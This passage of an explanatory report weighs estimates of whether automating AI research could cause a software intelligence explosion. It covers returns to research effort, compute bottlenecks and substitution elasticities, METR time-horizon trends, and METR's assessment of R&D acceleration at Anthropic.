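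Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. But research and engineering staff across the whole AI industry grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate instead would raise r to 4.4. If research effort includes experiments as well as people, it grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8.

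Leading laboratories learn from work done elsewhere, which favours counting researchers across the industry, but much of their recent progress probably came from their own fast-growing staff, which favours counting only those. Using headcounts also assumes that every new employee is equally productive. Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate shakier than most people realise, and argue that experiments are now the best way to improve them.

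### Better AI and cheaper AI

Jones's law has only one level of technology, so Tadepalli's objection about first-year students applies to it. Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, weighted by how many hours they take people. *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks.

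A laboratory needs every kind of research task done, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, ε (epsilon). At 0, replacement is impossible. Above 1, it is easy enough that a shortage of one input never caps output. Tadepalli's main estimate for research tasks is 0.61.

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes so efficient that its labour is practically unlimited. All the human researchers can then move to the remaining 10%. If ε is 0, total research effort rises tenfold. In general, if AI can do a share α of the tasks, research effort can rise by at most a factor of

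(1 − α)^(−1/(1−ε)),

which comes to about 370 when α is 0.9 and ε is 0.61. No further gain in efficiency can raise this ceiling. The laboratory has to wait until AI can do more of the tasks.

Capability alone can't sustain an explosion either. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 people and enough chips to do the work of 10,000 more. Even if AI learns to do every task, total effort can't exceed that of 11,000 researchers, because the same computing power has to cover more kinds of work. If effort is fixed and problems keep getting harder, percentage growth slows.

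An explosion therefore needs two values of r to be above 1. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, *efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles, and *capability returns* are the number of times the ceiling on research effort doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates. In this model, AI never has to take over all the research, as long as the part that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

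### How Tadepalli estimated the two returns

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth combines four earlier estimates. The last column shows the efficiency returns that each estimate would imply by itself.

| What the estimate measures | Growth in efficiency per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
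| Compute needed to pretrain a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The first estimate gets half the weight because the compute needed to run a model determines how many copies the chips can run. The other three get a sixth each. This gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Weighting all four equally would give 0.92, which is below the threshold. Dropping the last estimate and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the original result to about 1.24.

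Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons. The model assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli then estimates how working hours are divided between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the horizon growth that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

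There is little data on long tasks. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli's calculation includes every task over an hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting ε to 0 instead of 0.61 alone also lowers them to about 1.4, and making both changes lowers them to about 0.54.

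Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different random combination of plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency seems more likely than capability to be the limiting factor.

The 49% is the share of input combinations that lead to an intelligence explosion. It is not the probability of one, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, not to express how likely each value is. The median of the lower return is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold, so a small change to one range could push the share well above or below half. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of those in the fastest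 fifth. The simulations also can't account for mistakes in the model itself, which leaves out experiments and treats AI that outdoes the best human at a task as merely more efficient.

Davidson and Houlden give probabilities, though these are judgements too. They think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress at about 20%.

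### Experiments need chips too

A million AI researchers could think of many experiments, but they would still need chips to run them. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs the researchers themselves.

Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. It also argues that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop failing experiments early and rely more on small tests. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

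However, small tests may miss the improvements that matter most. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic changes that help large models most also take the most compute to find and check. The estimate in the last row of the efficiency table supports this. Gundlach and colleagues, who produced it, accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in language-model efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves only about 2.6-fold from changes that help equally at any scale. If a laboratory's hardware stopped growing, gains from changes that help more at larger scale might largely stop. But the largest models are already enormous, and laboratories may not yet have found all the improvements that work at their present scale.

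Fixed hardware could also make duplication worse, which is why Davidson and Houlden halve λ in that case. If idea difficulty stays the same, halving λ would cut Ho and Whitfill's r from 1.26 to 0.63 for vision and from 1.89 to 0.95 for language models. Even the highest estimate based on a single field would then fall just short of the threshold.

How much more progress is possible before chips run short depends heavily on how far researchers can replace experiments. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson considers a standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the formula gives labour and compute equal weight, the limit is twofold with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 500-fold with 0.9.

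### Can researchers replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from what laboratories bought. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If wages rise relative to the price of computing and a laboratory responds by using much more computing per employee, computing must be a good substitute for employees.

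Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, laboratories bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research spending. Buyers spend a larger share on something that has become cheaper only if they can substitute it for other things.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. They assumed that a useful experiment has to be close to the size of the laboratory's largest model, or a fixed fraction of it. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments and a shrinking share on wages, so they probably can't do without the experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at −0.10, with a standard error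 of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results have opposite implications. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion needs only r above 1, as in Jones's law. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

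The data can't show which version is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and none includes a direct figure for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. On the other hand, accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the first result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

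Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either one halting progress, which is some evidence against the strictest limit. This is a good argument against a low elasticity for raw computing power, but a weaker one if laboratories need full-size experiments, because the number of those has changed much less.

### What AI laboratories reported in November 2026

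These estimates come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. Newer reports describe laboratories where AI already does a substantial part.

OpenAI's November figures, including the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, show that its agents have quickly improved at longer tasks. In October they succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. The task length they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

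That is good evidence of rising capability but weaker evidence of rising efficiency, where Tadepalli's model has the smallest margin. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, which would raise efficiency more directly. Success rates also don't measure the share of work that AI has taken over, because if an agent fails about half the time and nobody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail, someone has to check everything it does.

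METR's figures show a similar rise in capability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 110 days, compared with METR's earlier estimates of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023. In Tadepalli's calculation, the newest figure would raise the capability returns from 3.45 to about 4.1 and leave the efficiency returns at 1.07.

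The trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it in several ways to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler also couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too.

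A constant doubling time of 3.6 months would be very fast exponential growth, not acceleration. The drop from 196 days suggests acceleration, but the latest drop, from 131 to 110 days, is less clear because 110 lies within the earlier estimate's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Laboratories kept adding staff and chips throughout, so a shorter doubling time doesn't show that AI's own research caused the speedup.

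### Did AI double the speed of progress at Anthropic?

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusual access to the company. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

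Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain.

Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that AI is now much closer to automating AI research than Davidson had thought, but that the case for an explosion afterwards is only moderately stronger. A modest improvement in AI led to a large increase in useful research labour, which strengthens one part of the loop. A doubling in speed also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would almost immediately stop extra labour from helping. Davidson still finds it plausible that the shortage will begin to matter a little later.

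Even the argument against an immediate shortage is weaker than it looks. If AI caused only slightly more than half of the extra speed, it made progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible even under the twofold limit that an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so nobody has yet observed the loop on fixed hardware. Comparing two periods also can't show whether progress jumped once or is still accelerating.

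### What if people remain the slowest part?

Time horizons are measured mainly on tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result quickly, which is rarely possible for a choice of research direction.

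Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they don't assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

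That argument is strongest for the wider economy, since an AI laboratory can adopt its own tools much faster than other companies. But a laboratory still has managers who choose between projects, allocate chips and decide when a model is ready, and it may keep people in those roles even after AI could fill them.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work also casts doubt on Tadepalli's capability returns, which depend on the assumption that a longer time horizon eventually covers every kind of task. Suppose that a tenth of research work depends on judgement that AI doesn't acquire at any time horizon. Research effort could then rise by no more than the 10- to 370-fold in the earlier example. With λ at 0.6, that increase would make research 4 to 35 times as fast at first, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.
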